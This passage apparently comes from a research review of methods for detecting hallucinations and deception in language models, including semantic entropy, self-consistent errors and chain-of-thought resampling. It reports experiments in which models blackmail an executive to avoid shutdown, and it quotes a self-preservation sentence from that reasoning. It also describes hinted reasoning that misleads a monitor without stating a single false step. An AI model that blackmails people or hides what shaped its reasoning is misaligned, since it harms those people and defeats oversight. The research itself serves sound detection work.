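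There is little direct evidence on deliberate deception. The news studies concern published articles, the athlete's lie comes from a role-play, and Zolfaghari does not claim that the models trained on wrong answers still knew the right ones. None of these experiments rewords a lie that a model told in pursuit of its own goal and checks whether a detector still catches it. Even that experiment would be hard to interpret for a probe, because feeding the paraphrase back into the model produces new activations. These may reflect the false claim but not whatever intention was present when the model first made it.

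### Asking the same model again

Resampling avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need a detector that recognises lies. In the usual procedure, which *SAC3* (2023) describes, the tester takes one answer, samples several more with greater randomness, and scores how far they disagree with the first, from 0 for full agreement to 1. If a model has made up a detail, it will often make up a different one next time. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied this idea to free-form text and compared five measures of agreement, from shared word sequences to asking a language model.

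*Semantic entropy* measures the disagreement in meaning alone. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy of a question x is then

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in a group. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace them.

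Suppose that a model answers ten times when asked what year a bridge opened. Six answers give 1931, three give 1932 and one gives 1935, all in different words. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90,

using natural logarithms. If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be log 10, or 2.30, even if all ten gave the same year.

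Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on wording. However, grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one case, answers that gave only a year were separated from those that gave the full date, which caused a false alarm.

Paraphrasing one answer cannot replace sampling new ones. Ten faithful paraphrases of "the bridge opened in 1931" have the same meaning and fall into one group, so the entropy across groups is zero whether or not the year is right.

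Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that writes a biography twice may mention different facts each time. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into individual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

### Falsehoods that the model repeats

If the bridge opened in 1913 and all ten answers give 1931, the semantic entropy is again zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address errors a model learned from its training data or lies it tells to gain a reward. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar added that the most dangerous failures occur when a system does something bad confidently and systematically.

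Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 new samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. The AUC can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors don't vary in meaning across samples, while some correct answers do. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors.

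A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore often reveal a disagreement, but not which model is right. Tan and colleagues instead had a second model read the first model's answer and combined probes on both models. This raised the AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

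Both a systematic lie and an honest misconception should produce the same answer repeatedly. To tell them apart, a tester can change the model's incentives and see whether its answer changes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and kept the question only if all ten answers agreed. It then added a hint that pressed the model to choose another answer, and treated a switch as deceptive because the new answer contradicted the model's earlier belief.

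Ten matching answers are good but imperfect evidence of a belief. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time would still pass the filter in about 35% of cases. The hint might also have changed the model's mind, in which case it did not lie. Asking again without the hint would not show whether this happened, because the model would no longer have the information that may have persuaded it.

### Resampling one step of the reasoning

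Gupta and colleagues argue that a claim about why a model did something requires an intervention, because a correlation could have other explanations. In a chain of thought, a tester can intervene by removing one sentence, letting the model continue from that point many times, and seeing whether its decisions change.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies resampling to a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company executive is having an affair and will shut it down that afternoon. Some models blackmail him, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models and resampled 100 continuations for every sentence.

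A removed idea often returns a few sentences later, which can make an important step look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore repeated the resampling until the idea stayed away, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They then measured the sentence's effect as

D(p(A′) ‖ p(A)),

where p(A) is the distribution of outcomes with the sentence present, p(A′) is the distribution when its content never appears, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two are identical.

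Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, the fewest of any category, and their effect was a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmailed the executive half of the time, a divergence of that size would mean a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to threaten him with exposure, had a larger effect.

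Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations. Their result is evidence against taking a stated motive at face value, but it doesn't show that the models had no such motive. News of the shutdown remained in the prompt throughout, so it could have influenced the decision without any sentence about survival. The researchers call the result suggestive and note that their method does not examine the models' internal activations.

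### Why sampled replacements differ from handwritten ones

The same researchers tested whether inserting a sentence of doubt or ethical concern would prevent blackmail. They wrote some of the sentences by hand and took others from different chains of thought. For comparison, they sampled sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those that expressed the intended idea.

Handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan in 65% of cases, and sampled ones did so in 67%. But the handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, while sampled ones in some cases eliminated blackmail. The handwritten sentences often fitted poorly with the reasoning around them, and the model ignored them or soon returned to its earlier plan. A tester who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no influence on the decision. A paraphrase inserted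 into a chain of thought carries a similar risk if the model would not have written it.

Sampled sentences have a drawback too. When the model writes a sentence of doubt in context, it may also mention a specific alternative, such as appealing to the board. The sentence's effect could then come more from the alternative than from the doubt.

### Reasoning that misleads without a false step

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

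The more of the original reasoning the researchers kept, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused most of it. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and when to reconsider. Across all the answers they collected, the word "Wait", which often comes before the model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

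As with the biased loan summaries, a faithful paraphrase would preserve much of this influence because it comes from which content was selected. A monitor that searched the reasoning for one clear lie might find none, even though the reasoning as a whole leads to a false answer and hides what prompted it.
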